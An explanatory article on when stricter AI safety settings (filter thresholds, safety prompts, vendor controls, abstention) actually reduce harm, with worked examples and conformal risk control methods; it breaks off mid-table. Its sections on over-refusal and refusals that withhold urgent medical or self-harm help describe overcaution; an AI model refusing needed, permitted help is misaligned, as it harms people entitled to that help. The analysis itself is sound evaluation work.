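# Monotonic response to safety controls in AI systems

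## What it means for a safety control to be monotonic

A safety control is any adjustable part of an AI system whose purpose is to reduce harm. Examples are the threshold of a content filter, the refusal setting of a chat model, and the safety prompt, a developer's standing instruction about what a model should refuse. Such controls usually have several settings, from looser to stricter. A control is monotonic if a stricter setting never makes the system less safe. The term comes from mathematics, where a monotonic function may stay level but never reverses direction.

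Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot behind a filter with three settings. The filter estimates how risky each question and answer is, and blocks any that score above a chosen level. After a complaint about an abusive answer, the operator moves the filter from the middle setting to the strictest. She expects fewer harmful answers in exchange for some refusals of innocent questions. It probably doesn't occur to her that the strictest setting could let through harm that the middle one had stopped, or cause new harm.

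Researchers expect much the same. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026), a paper on building order into a model's internal computation, says that a rise in the stated risk of a situation should not lead to a more permissive response, and that extra safety instructions should not leave the model's internal representations less constrained. This norm is hard to dispute, but finding out whether a particular filter or prompt satisfies it takes proof or testing, and both require stating the norm exactly first.

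### The definition

Let *s* and *t* be two settings of the same control, with *t* the stricter. Let *H* be the harm measure, a number that goes up when the system does more harm. In most tests *H* is the harm rate, the share of test cases in which the system does the harm that the tester is counting. The control is monotonic if, for every such pair of settings,

*H*(*t*) ≤ *H*(*s*).

A pair of settings that breaks the inequality is called a reversal, and one reversal refutes the claim that the control is monotonic. With three settings ordered from loosest to strictest, the tester only needs to compare the loosest with the middle and the middle with the strictest. If both inequalities hold, so does the one between the loosest and the strictest.

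The inequality allows *H* to stay the same, so a dial that has no effect is monotonic. It also doesn't require any setting to be safe. A filter that lets through 60% of harmful requests at its loosest setting and 55% at its strictest satisfies the inequality.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that no guardrail can exactly enforce a ban on outputs by inspecting them, if the ban concerns their meaning or effect. A vendor therefore cannot promise in general that the strict setting is safe. The result does not rule out the more modest promise of monotonicity, which is that the strict setting is no worse than the mild one.

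### Four choices that make the claim testable

To test the inequality, an evaluator first has to specify the settings and their order, the harm measure, the inputs, and the level at which the claim must hold.

Settings are easy to rank by strictness when the control is a single threshold, but most deployments combine several parts. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) treats a guardrail as a system prompt plus a content filter, and searches over combinations of the two. A firm prompt with a loose filter is neither stricter nor looser than a mild prompt with a tight filter. The settings therefore form a partial order, and the monotonicity claim covers only the pairs that can be ranked. The tester also has to fix the ranking before seeing any results, based on how the control works. Ranking the settings afterwards by how much each one blocked would hide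 failures such as a "strict" mode that blocks less than the "mild" one, which occurs in at least one filter.

Evaluators must also choose how to measure harm. *Auto-Tuning* scores every configuration on four metrics: attack success rate on requests for malware, attack success rate on jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards), harmful output on benign prompts, and response time. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial or harmful prompts that obtain a harmful answer. If one configuration does better than another on malware but worse on jailbreaks, evaluators can't say which is safer until they decide which metric counts or how to weigh them.

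The language of the inputs can affect how well a safety classifier performs. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, ran 20 safety classifiers and general models on matched prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. On general-topic prompts, Azure AI Content Safety, the family of classifiers behind Microsoft's filters, scored 80.0 in English and 74.5 in the Southeast Asian languages. Google's Model Armor scored 79.1 and 72.5. These scores summarise a classifier's performance across all its thresholds, so they cannot reveal a reversal between two of them. They do mean that an operator who tests a filter in English and serves customers in Tamil will overestimate how well it works for those customers. A finding of monotonicity should likewise be applied only to the inputs tested, unless there is a reason to extend it to others.

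Claims about safety also differ in level, and can concern every input, the average across inputs, each group of users, or the system's behaviour when someone is trying to break it.

| Level | What must hold whenever *t* is stricter than *s* | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Case by case | No input gets a less safe response at *t* than at *s* | One input that *t* handles less safely |
| Average | The harm rate over a stated set of inputs is no higher at *t* | A higher harm rate over that set |
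| Group | The harm rate within each group of users is no higher at *t* | One group whose harm rate rises |
| Under attack | The best attack against *t* succeeds no more often than the best attack against *s* | An attack on *t* that beats every attack on *s* |

Case-by-case monotonicity over all possible inputs is the strongest claim in the table and implies the other three. If no input gets worse, the average can't get worse either, whether over everyone or within a group. The claim also covers attackers who rewrite prompts, because each rewritten prompt is itself an input and so works no better against the stricter setting than against the looser one. The group claim implies the average claim, provided the groups cover everyone and the mix of users stays the same. Average monotonicity is the easiest to measure, but it implies none of the other three.

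A fair test of the claim in the attack row lets attackers search for the best method against each setting separately, because real attackers adapt. Running one fixed list of jailbreaks against both settings tests only the average claim, on a set of adversarial inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop replaces a mild safety prompt with a firmer one and tries both on the same 1,000 questions. Assume for now that the model always answers a given question the same way.

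| | Harmless under the firm prompt | Harmful under the firm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless under the mild prompt | 885 | 15 |
| Harmful under the mild prompt | 40 | 60 |

The model gives 100 harmful answers under the mild prompt and 75 under the firm one, which removes 40 of the original harmful answers but adds 15 new ones. The harm rate falls from 10.0% to 7.5%, so average monotonicity holds on this set. Case-by-case monotonicity fails because the model answers 15 questions less safely under the firm prompt. A safety prompt can add harmful answers because it affects everything the model writes, unlike a filter that only deletes text.

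The shop could not have learned any of this from the two harm rates alone. The rates would be 10.0% and 7.5% whether the firm prompt removed 25 harmful answers and added none, or removed all 100 and added 75 new ones. The shop needs a question-by-question record to tell these cases apart.

The shop may care who received the 15. Say that 200 of the questions were in Tamil, and that 12 of the added harmful answers fell there but only 5 of the removed ones. Tamil speakers then get 7 more harmful answers than before, a rise of 3.5 percentage points, while everybody else gets 32 fewer. The average claim survives and the group claim fails. (Abstention, where a system declines to answer when its confidence is low, can produce the same pattern, with fewer errors overall and more for one group.)

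Real language models pick their words partly at random, and this complicates the case-by-case claim. A model may give a harmful answer on Tuesday to a question it handled well on Monday, with no change of setting. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a paper on guard models that advise a language model rather than block its answers outright, has a definition that fits. It gives each output *y* a risk *r*(*y*) between 0 and 1, with 0 for anything that complies with the policy, and takes the average over the outputs that the system might produce for input *x*:

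*R*(*x*) = E[*r*(*Y*)].

Case-by-case monotonicity then means that *R*(*x*) is no higher at the stricter setting, for every *x*. Suppose each of 1,000 questions has a 10% chance of a harmful answer under the mild prompt and a 5% chance under the firm one. The firm prompt is better on every question, but if each question is asked once under each prompt, about 45 will by chance get a harmless answer under the mild prompt and a harmful one under the firm prompt (0.90 × 0.05 × 1,000). So if the model answers at random, the 15 added answers above prove nothing about any individual question. The shop would have to ask each of those questions many times under both prompts.

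### More refusals are not a reversal

Stricter settings also cause false refusals, in which the system refuses a request it should have answered. *Command A* (2025), a technical report by the language model company Cohere, calls this over-refusal and lists two typical sources: words with both an innocent and a dangerous sense, and plain requests for information about safety topics.

Making a safety control stricter ordinarily increases false refusals. Tasawong and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the threshold of two purpose-built safety classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B. At a lower, stricter threshold, a classifier catches more harmful material, but a smaller share of what it flags is actually harmful. The score that balances these two measures peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, far below the 0.5 that developers commonly use. An operator can reasonably dislike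 the extra false alarms and return to a looser setting, but the false alarms are not a reversal, because *H* fell or stayed the same.

Confusing overcaution with unsafe behavior causes two problems. If every irritating filter counts as unsafe, the claim of monotonicity fails everywhere and becomes uninformative. If an operator labels every complaint about a strict setting "overcautious", a real reversal can go unnoticed for months.

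### When the refusal is the harm

The distinction between inconvenience and harm holds only when a refusal merely annoys the user. Someone with chest pain who asks a chatbot what to do and is politely advised to consult a professional may be worse off than someone who got an imperfect answer.

*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark, scores medical answers separately for commission harm (dangerous advice) and omission harm (withholding necessary help). On one scenario in its harm-reduction group, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 out of 4 for omission harm over five runs, while Claude Opus scored 0.0 and the DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini models scored 0.2 each. These figures compare different models, so they are not evidence of what happens when someone tightens one control. They do show that testers can measure withheld help, and that it varies widely between models that all seem careful.

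The measured harm rate can also be wrong. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) discusses the benchmark's results and reports that a standard language-model judge gave an omission score of zero to 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful. Agreement between judge and physician was κ = 0.045, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such automated judges do much of the scoring in safety tests. A tester who relies on one may report a falling harm rate when the harm has only shifted into forms the judge does not detect.

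Suppose the shop's firm prompt also turned away 30 people who urgently needed help and whom the mild prompt had helped. If only harmful answers count, the total falls from 100 to 75. If each harmful refusal counts as much as a harmful answer, the total rises from 100 to 105, and the control has a reversal. If each harmful refusal has weight *w*, the control has a reversal when 75 + 30*w* exceeds 100, which happens when *w* is above five sixths. Facts about the chatbot don't determine *w*, so the operator has to choose it, preferably in writing and before the test.

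Microsoft's documentation provides a less hypothetical example. Microsoft grades text about self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and the low grade includes personal accounts from people looking for professional help. The sample text for that grade is a message from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and is asking for advice. For text models on Microsoft's serverless service, the default filter blocks medium and high severity, so the message gets through. If an operator tightens the filter by one step to block low severity as well, the system becomes safer as measured by the amount of self-harm content that gets through, but it also blocks this request for help.

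*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* raises a related worry, that withholding permissible information can keep people from recognising a danger. People who are refused often cannot tell why. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* points out that the same generic refusal can come from a model that lacks the answer, from training that makes the model withhold it, or from a filter that removed it afterwards.

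### The controls that vendors offer

Four vendors document adjustable safety controls in some detail: Cohere's *Safety Modes*, Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models, the severity levels in Microsoft's Foundry service on Azure, and the filter strengths in AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The table ranks the settings by what each vendor says they do, which for Azure differs from what the labels suggest.

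| Control | Settings, loosest to strictest | What the setting changes | What the vendor promises about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere safety modes | Off (older models only), Contextual, Strict | A written instruction to the model | Strict gives an "extra safe experience" |
| Google block thresholds | Off, Block few, Block some, Block most | The estimated probability of harm at which the filter blocks | More blocking at each step |
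| Azure severity levels | Off, High, Medium, Low | The severity at which the filter flags content | Contradictory (see below) |
| Amazon Bedrock filter strengths | None, Low, Medium, High | How confident the classifier must be before the filter blocks | Less harmful content at each step |

Amazon Web Services (AWS) comes closest to promising monotonicity outright. It says that as a customer raises the filter strength, "the probability of seeing harmful content in your application decreases". This is the average claim, and AWS doesn't state the inputs or the measure. The technical reference *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* repeats the claim, but it also says customers can set the filter's action to "none". The filter then reports what it detects without blocking anything, so raising the strength changes nothing for the user.

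Google's promise is about how much content is blocked. The Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not its severity. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me", which may get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many readers would find the second sentence more severe. Google advises developers to run tests.

In the cloud version, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, customers can choose between a method that uses probability alone and one that blocks content when either probability or severity reaches the threshold. The settings therefore form only a partial order, since some pairs can't be ranked by strictness. For example, the probability method at "low and above" blocks content with low probability and negligible severity, which the combined method at "medium and above" allows. But the combined method blocks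 content with negligible probability and medium severity, which the probability method allows. The same page also gives two defaults, Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models in one place and "block medium and above" in another, so an operator who has never changed the setting should check which one she has.

Microsoft's documentation for Azure contradicts itself about which content filter threshold is strictest. It describes the Low threshold as flagging content of low severity and above, and the High threshold as flagging only the most severe content, so Low must block the most. Yet the same table labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". An earlier Microsoft page, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, called filtering at low, medium and high severity the strictest configuration, which agrees with the described behaviour and contradicts the new labels.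 Microsoft also advises customers to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds". If the descriptions are right, customers who follow this advice would get the loosest filter available.

*Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI* (Kumar, 2025) describes a customer's four hours with Azure support without a clear answer on which direction was stricter. Kumar then tested the setting and found that "high" in the web portal blocked more. Most likely, the portal's scale measures the amount of blocking and the documented scale measures the severity of content, so "high" means stricter filtering in the portal but looser filtering in the documentation. Microsoft's moderation for AI features on Windows uses "low" for the stricter level. A tester who ranked Azure's thresholds by their labels could wrongly report that the filter responds in reverse,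 even though it works as described.

Cohere's modes differ from a threshold because the setting swaps one paragraph of instructions for another. Lowering a threshold blocks everything it blocked before and some more, but the stricter of two paragraphs does this only if someone writes it that way, and the current versions don't quite manage it. The strict instruction tells the model to reject violence, hate, misinformation and sex, to avoid profanity, and to give no instructions for regulated, controlled or illegal activities. The contextual instruction permits information on those subjects but forbids any content that could "directly or indirectly lead to harmful outcomes", a clause with no equivalent in the strict instruction. The contextual wording therefore forbids advice that is legal and polite but dangerous, such as advice on extreme fasting, while the strict wording arguably does not.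 Only a test can show whether the models behave differently as a result. In the instructions for older models, both modes tell the model to send people who want medical advice to a professional, but only the contextual one adds that it may give relevant information where the context calls for it.

Several of these settings also stop applying in some uses, without any action by the operator. Cohere applies contextual mode to any request that includes tools or documents, whatever mode the customer selected, and warns that the modes are not optimised for its Command A Reasoning model when reasoning is on. On Azure, the guardrail on an agent (a model that can call tools and take actions) entirely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail has no violence control for tool calls, so those calls are not scanned for violence. A guardrail that the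 developer names in a single request also overrides the one on the deployment, except that requests with images get the default. A test that compares Cohere's strict and contextual modes on requests with documents therefore compares contextual mode with itself, and passes without having tested strict mode.

None of the four vendors documents a harm rate for each setting. *Command A* comes closest, with a table that reports over-refusal rates of 8.3% in contextual mode and 10.2% in strict mode, and accuracy of 75.4% and 87.5%, respectively. Accuracy here is the mean of two scores, one on prompts the model should answer and one on prompts it should refuse. In contextual mode, the model therefore refused about 59% of the prompts it should have refused, and in strict mode about 85%.

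Cohere used separate prompt sets for the two modes, so this does not prove that strict mode is safer. Other companies' models received the same mode instructions, and GPT-4o's over-refusal rate was 21.3% under the contextual instruction and 10.4% under the strict one. The different prompts could explain this entire drop, which would otherwise suggest that the stricter instruction made the model more willing to answer. Testing whether *H*(strict) is at most *H*(contextual) would require running the same prompts in both modes, and Cohere has not published such a comparison.

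## Threshold filters and abstention

A threshold filter, which blocks anything that scores at or above a chosen risk level, is the easiest safety control to prove monotonic. However, the proof covers only the filter, and operators usually build other components around it. A stricter threshold can be less safe than a looser one, depending on what the system does with blocked requests and how the tester counts them.

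### The proof for a plain filter

Suppose a test has *n* cases. Case *i* has a risk score *s*ᵢ, and its answer does an amount of harm *h*ᵢ ≥ 0 if it reaches the user. At threshold *τ* the filter blocks every case with *s*ᵢ ≥ *τ*, and a blocked answer does no harm. The harm rate is then

*H*(*τ*) = (1/*n*) × (the sum of *h*ᵢ over all cases with *s*ᵢ < *τ*).

Lowering the threshold from *τ* to *τ*′ leaves every blocked case blocked, because any score at or above *τ* is also above *τ*′, and it may block more. Each newly blocked case removes its *h*ᵢ from the sum, and no terms are added, so *H*(*τ*′) ≤ *H*(*τ*). The argument applies to each case separately, so it proves the case-by-case claim as well as the average one.

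Lowering the threshold never lets more harm through, however inaccurate the scores are. This would be true even if the scores were random numbers, although lowering the threshold would then block many harmless answers for little benefit.

The proof requires that the scores stay fixed when the threshold moves, that blocked cases do no harm, and that *n* stays the same. Real systems can violate any of these conditions.

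In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested a gate of this kind on AI assistants for biology. A controller, either a set of rules or another language model, scores each draft answer and can warn, redact or refuse. The gate keeps the controller's intervention if the score reaches a threshold *t* and otherwise restores the draft, so a lower *t* is stricter. The 22 thresholds run from 0 to 1.01, and each one keeps every intervention that a higher threshold would keep.

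Unlike a block, a warning or a redaction still leaves text for the user to read, so the proof applies to nested interventions of this kind only if the edited text is never more harmful than the draft. Mahato tried to check such edits with three language models as judges. The judges identified the direction of a planted change in 36% to 59% of cases, below the required 90%, so none qualified. The study measures interventions and benchmark scores but not harm at each threshold, so it can't show whether harm fell at every step.

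### Fallback models

Suppose the shop with the customer-service chatbot wants blocked customers to get some answer, so it sends every blocked question to a second, cheaper model with less safety training. The table sorts 1,000 invented questions by risk score.

| Risk score | Questions | Harmful answers if the main model replies | Harmful answers if the fallback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 800 | 8 | (never used) |
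| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 150 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.8 and above | 50 | 20 | 15 |

With no filter, customers get 8 + 6 + 20 = 34 harmful answers. A threshold of 0.8 sends the riskiest 50 questions to the fallback, and the total falls to 8 + 6 + 15 = 29. A threshold of 0.5 sends another 150 questions there, and the total rises to 8 + 30 + 15 = 53. If the shop had refused the blocked questions instead, the totals would have been 34, 14 and 8.

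The filter has worked as designed, and its blocked sets are still nested. The stricter setting does more harm because the main model handles the middle group of questions well and the fallback handles it badly. In general, tightening the threshold changes total harm by the fallback's harm minus the main model's harm on the newly diverted questions. The fallback's good record on the riskiest 50 doesn't help predict that change. A shop that tested the filter only at 0.8 would correctly conclude that it reduces harm, and could then increase harm by tightening it.

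A fixed refusal message avoids the problem, if the refusal itself does no harm. So does a fallback that is at least as safe as the main model on every question it might receive. (Operators can also rebuild the whole system so that its blocks are nested, which is a larger job.)

### Retries

Some systems respond to a blocked draft by generating another one. The risk score then applies to individual drafts rather than to the question, so each new draft is another chance for harmful content to get past the filter.

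Suppose that, for one awkward question, 10 of every 100 drafts are harmful. The loose setting passes 5 of the harmful drafts and 85 of the harmless ones, while the strict setting passes 4 harmful drafts and 40 harmless ones.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful answer, no retries | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Chance of a harmful answer, one retry | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Chance of a harmful answer, retrying until a draft passes | 5.6% | 9.1% |

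Without retries, the strict setting is safer, as the proof shows, but a single retry can reverse this order. If a share *a* of all drafts is harmful and passes, and a share *b* is harmless and passes, then a system that retries until a draft passes delivers a harmful answer with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A stricter setting lowers both *a* and *b*, and this probability rises whenever *b* falls by a larger proportion than *a*. This is likely when the classifier confidently scores the remaining harmful drafts as safe, because tightening the threshold then removes mostly harmless drafts.

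A new draft can change the gate's decision. Mahato generated three draft answers to each of 120 prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the answers and another Gemini model moderating them, the gate's decision differed between the three drafts for 19% of the prompts. Malformed output from the moderator may explain some of these changes, but they would still help or hurt a system that retries.

### Counting only the answered cases

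If a system retries until a draft passes the filter, its harm rate becomes the rate among drafts that pass rather than among all drafts. A tester who divides by the number of answered cases makes the same change to the reported rate, even if the system never retries.

A stricter setting lowers the harm rate among answered questions only if the answers it removes are harmful more often than average. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. At its loose setting it answers 900, and 45 of those answers are harmful. At its strict setting it answers 500, and 40 are harmful. The harm rate over all questions falls from 4.5% to 4.0%, but the rate among answered questions rises from 5.0% to 8.0%, because only 5 of the 400 answers removed (1.25%) were harmful.

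Both figures are correct. The rate over all cases measures how much harm the system does, and the rate among answered cases measures how much a user should trust an answer the system gives. Readers get confused when a report gives one rate and they assume it is the other. Research on abstention mostly uses the rate among answered cases, and by that measure caution does not help everyone.

### Abstention can make the remaining answers worse for some groups

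When a classifier can abstain, a higher confidence threshold is the stricter setting. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five datasets in which earlier researchers had found that models rely on a misleading cue. For example, chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung often show a chest tube already in place. A model can learn to look for the tube and then miss the fluid in patients who don't have a tube yet and most need the diagnosis.

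Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups, one for every combination of correct label and cue, then raised the confidence threshold. The model had no information about which group a case belonged to. Average accuracy among answered cases improved on all five datasets. The table shows the results for the group with the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy in the worst group as abstention rises |
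|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Tube or other support device | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic comment | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

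Even on MultiNLI, where every group's accuracy improved, the gap between groups grew. When the model answered only half the examples instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. A second confidence measure gave similar results.

The explanation lies in how confident the model is when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues define the margin of a prediction as its confidence if the prediction is correct, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A confident error therefore has a large negative margin. At threshold *τ* the model abstains on every case with a margin between −*τ* and *τ*. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the margins, accuracy among the answered cases is

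*A*(*τ*) = (1 − *F*(*τ*)) / (*F*(−*τ*) + 1 − *F*(*τ*)).

The numerator is the share of cases that the model answers correctly, and the denominator is that share plus the share it answers wrongly. Abstention removes cases from the middle of the distribution, so the ratio depends on how much of the distribution lies in each tail.

Suppose 90% of cases belong to a large group whose margins are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The other 10% belong to a small group with the same spread but a mean of −0.5. With no abstention, the model is right on 84% of the large group and 31% of the small one. If the model abstains below a confidence of 1, which is a predicted probability of 88% on the scale Jones and colleagues use, accuracy among answered cases rises to 96% in the large group and falls to 18% in the small one. Overall accuracy rises from 79% to 90%, so an operator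 who looked only at that figure would miss the decline in the small group.

Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the margins are symmetric around their mean and satisfy a mild condition on shape, which the normal distribution meets, then accuracy rises steadily with the threshold when the model starts at 50% or better and falls steadily when it starts below 50%. CelebA's worst group started below 50%. The 50% rule does not always hold for real data, however. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device started above 50%, and their accuracy still fell at high thresholds. Their margins were skewed towards confident errors, so the theorem does not apply to them.

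All of this is consistent with the proof for a plain filter. If abstaining does no harm, raising the threshold can remove wrong answers but never add them, in any group. In the invented example, wrong answers fall from 69% of the small group's cases to 31%, and only the error rate among answered cases rises. If a radiologist reads every X-ray on which the model abstains, the number of wrong answers is arguably the better measure. A doctor looking at one confident "no fluid" has more reason to care about the error rate.

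Jones and colleagues also tested a remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to minimise the loss in whichever group is doing worst. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, and worst-group accuracy then improved consistently as abstention rose. The method needs group labels during training, which developers often don't have.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) later gave a way to choose the confidence threshold so that the error rate among answered cases stays close to a target, even though that rate can rise with the threshold. But its guarantee for abstention concerns the average over everyone, so a system could satisfy it and still show the pattern that Jones and colleagues found.

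### Choosing a setting with conformal risk control

An operator usually wants the loosest setting that keeps harm below some limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) provides a method for finding that setting from data. It extends conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use a model's results on a held-out sample to give a guarantee about its next case. The method works for any model, but its guarantee depends on monotonicity.

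Write *λ* for strictness, so that a larger *λ* is stricter. (For a filter, *λ* could be 1 minus the blocking threshold.) The loss *L*ᵢ(*λ*) is the harm on case *i* at that setting. The operator then takes these steps:

1. Choose a target *α* for the expected loss, and a loss that can never exceed some number *B*.
2. Collect *n* calibration cases of the kind the system will meet in use.
3. Find the average calibration loss *R*(*λ*) at each setting.
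4. Deploy the smallest *λ* that satisfies the inequality below, or the strictest setting if none does.

(*n*/(*n* + 1)) × *R*(*λ*) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Suppose the shop has 999 calibration questions, counts a harmful answer as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, and wants a harm rate of at most 5%. The inequality becomes (total loss + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.05, so total loss may be at most 49. If four settings from loosest to strictest give 83, 61, 49 and 22 harmful answers, the shop deploys the third, which is the loosest setting within the limit.

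The added 1 stands for the next customer's question, which the shop hasn't seen, so the method assumes its loss will be as large as possible. If the shop could see all 1,000 questions, including the next one, it could choose the loosest setting with an average loss of at most 5% over them. The next question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss at that setting would be at most 5%. Because the method assumes the largest possible loss for the next question, the setting it actually chooses is always at least as strict. If a stricter setting never increases the loss on any question, the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most 5%.

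The proof uses monotonicity only in that last step, but fails without it. The method also requires the loss on every case to be at most *α* at the strictest setting. Refusing everything would meet this requirement if a refusal counts as harmless.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so the setting chosen from a particular sample can miss the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp's pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%. An operator who needs assurance about the one setting she deploys should want a stronger guarantee.

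### Why the guarantee fails without monotonicity

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with a non-monotonic loss, the expected harm can be arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. In their counterexample, a harmful threshold is selected because it has low loss on the calibration data by chance.

Suppose a control has 200 settings, plus a final one that refuses everything. At each of the 200, every case has a 50% chance of a harmful answer, independently of the other settings. The operator has nine calibration cases and a target harm rate of 20%, so the rule accepts any setting with at most one harmful answer in nine. Each setting has about a 2% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of the 200 passes is 98%, and the rule deploys the loosest one that does. The expected harm rate on the next case is 49%, more than twice the target. If each setting were harmful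 99% of the time, a long enough list of settings would bring the expected rate close to 99%.

A monotonic loss prevents this because the losses at different settings can't vary independently. A case that is harmless at one setting is harmless at every stricter one, so adding settings doesn't add independent chances of a lucky result.

The size of the problem depends on the number of settings relative to the amount of data. With ten bad settings in the example, the expected harm rate would be about 9%, well within the target. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that, for the same counterexample, the method stays within its target when the number of calibration cases is large compared with the logarithm of the number of settings, and misses it when there are too few cases. For an operator with four settings and thousands of test cases, the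 danger is much smaller than "arbitrarily bad" suggests.

### Forcing the loss to be monotonic

The simplest repair is to replace each case's loss at a setting with its worst loss at that setting or any stricter one:

*L̃*ᵢ(*λ*) = the largest value of *L*ᵢ(*λ*′) over all *λ*′ ≥ *λ*.

The new loss never rises as strictness increases, so conformal risk control works on it. The guarantee also holds for the real loss, which is never larger than the new one.

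The repair can cause unnecessary refusals. Suppose the shop with the fallback model adds a final setting that refuses everything. With the 1,000 questions as calibration data and a 3% target, a setting may have at most 29 harmful answers. The threshold of 0.8 has exactly 29, but the threshold of 0.5 has 53, and the repair also counts all 53 of those questions against the threshold of 0.8. Both settings therefore fail, and the shop refuses everybody because of the 0.5 setting, which it never had to use.

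A less conservative fix applies the same operation to the average loss instead of each case's loss, but Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof that it meets the target holds only in the limit of infinite calibration data.

### Testing each setting separately

Learn then Test, another method that Angelopoulos and Bates developed with colleagues, doesn't require monotonicity because it chooses settings through a series of statistical tests. For each setting, the operator tests the hypothesis that the true harm rate is above the target, and she may deploy the setting only if the data reject that hypothesis. Running more tests makes it more likely that a setting with too high a harm rate will pass by chance, so each test has to meet a stricter standard. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests.

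The resulting guarantee is that, with a chosen probability such as 90% over the draw of the calibration data, the setting the operator deploys has a true harm rate at or below the target. For the shop with 999 questions, four settings and a 5% target, an exact binomial test with this correction accepts at most 36 harmful answers, while conformal risk control accepts up to 49.

If a control is monotonic in its true harm rate, approval of one setting covers every stricter one, so the operator can tighten it at any time. Otherwise, she can move only to settings that have passed their own tests. The fallback example shows why validating the medium setting doesn't establish that the high setting is acceptable.

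Mahato used the same approach to limit false refusals. He calculated an upper limit on how often the system intervened on legitimate questions for six combinations of model and controller, at 22 thresholds each. He applied a Bonferroni correction so that all 132 limits would hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, then chose the strictest threshold whose limit was at most 20%.

### Replacing monotonicity with stability

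Angelopoulos observes that monotonicity matters to the original proof only because it makes the choice of setting stable. A selection rule is *β*-stable if its expected loss on a case left out of the calibration data is at most *β* higher than the expected loss under a reference rule that uses every case. If the reference rule meets a target of *α* − *β*, the selection rule meets *α*. For monotonic losses *β* is zero, which recovers the original guarantee.

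The theorem assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the rule ignores their order. How much harm above the target it permits then depends on the loss:

- For any loss between 0 and 1, with a finite list of settings, independent cases and a strictest setting that has zero loss, the excess shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*.
- For a loss that changes smoothly with the setting, the excess is at most *L*/(*m*(*n* + 1)). Here *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss on any case can change, and *m* is the minimum slope of the average loss where it crosses the target. The average loss must also stay clear of the target at much looser settings, or removing one case could make the choice jump.
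- For abstention, the excess is at most 2 × max(*α*, 1 − *α*) × E[*K*]/(*n* + 1). *K* is the largest number of places that the chosen threshold moves, in a ranking of cases by confidence, when one case is removed.

The abstention result uses a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *α* for an abstention. The average loss is at most *α* exactly when the error rate among answered cases is at most *α*. The loss is non-monotonic because a stricter threshold can turn a right answer into an abstention, raising the loss from 0 to *α*.

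Angelopoulos tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among answered cases. The estimated *β* was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it, so non-monotonicity did little damage in this experiment. Learn then Test was much more conservative.

Angelopoulos estimates *β* by resampling the calibration data, and he has no proof that the estimate is reliable in general. An operator who uses it therefore has a well-motivated correction but not a full guarantee.

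Aldirawi and colleagues avoid the estimate. They assume that the losses lie between 0 and *B*, that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and that the strictest setting has a true average loss no higher than the target. With *m* settings, the original rule then has an expected loss of at most *α* + *D*, where

*D* = *B*√(log(2*m*)/(2*n*)) + *B*/(2√(2*n* log(2*m*))).

To get back to *α*, the operator runs the rule with a target of *α* − *D*, which the strictest setting must also meet. For 100 settings and *B* = 1, *D* is 0.056 with 1,000 calibration cases, 0.018 with 10,000 and 0.0056 with 100,000. A 5% target is out of reach with 1,000 cases because *D* is larger than the target. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the excess under this selection rule cannot, in general, shrink faster than √(log *m*/*n*).

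The next table applies each method to the shop's 999 questions, with four settings and a 5% target.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Harmful answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | A loss that never rises with strictness on any case | Expected harm rate of at most 5% | 49 |
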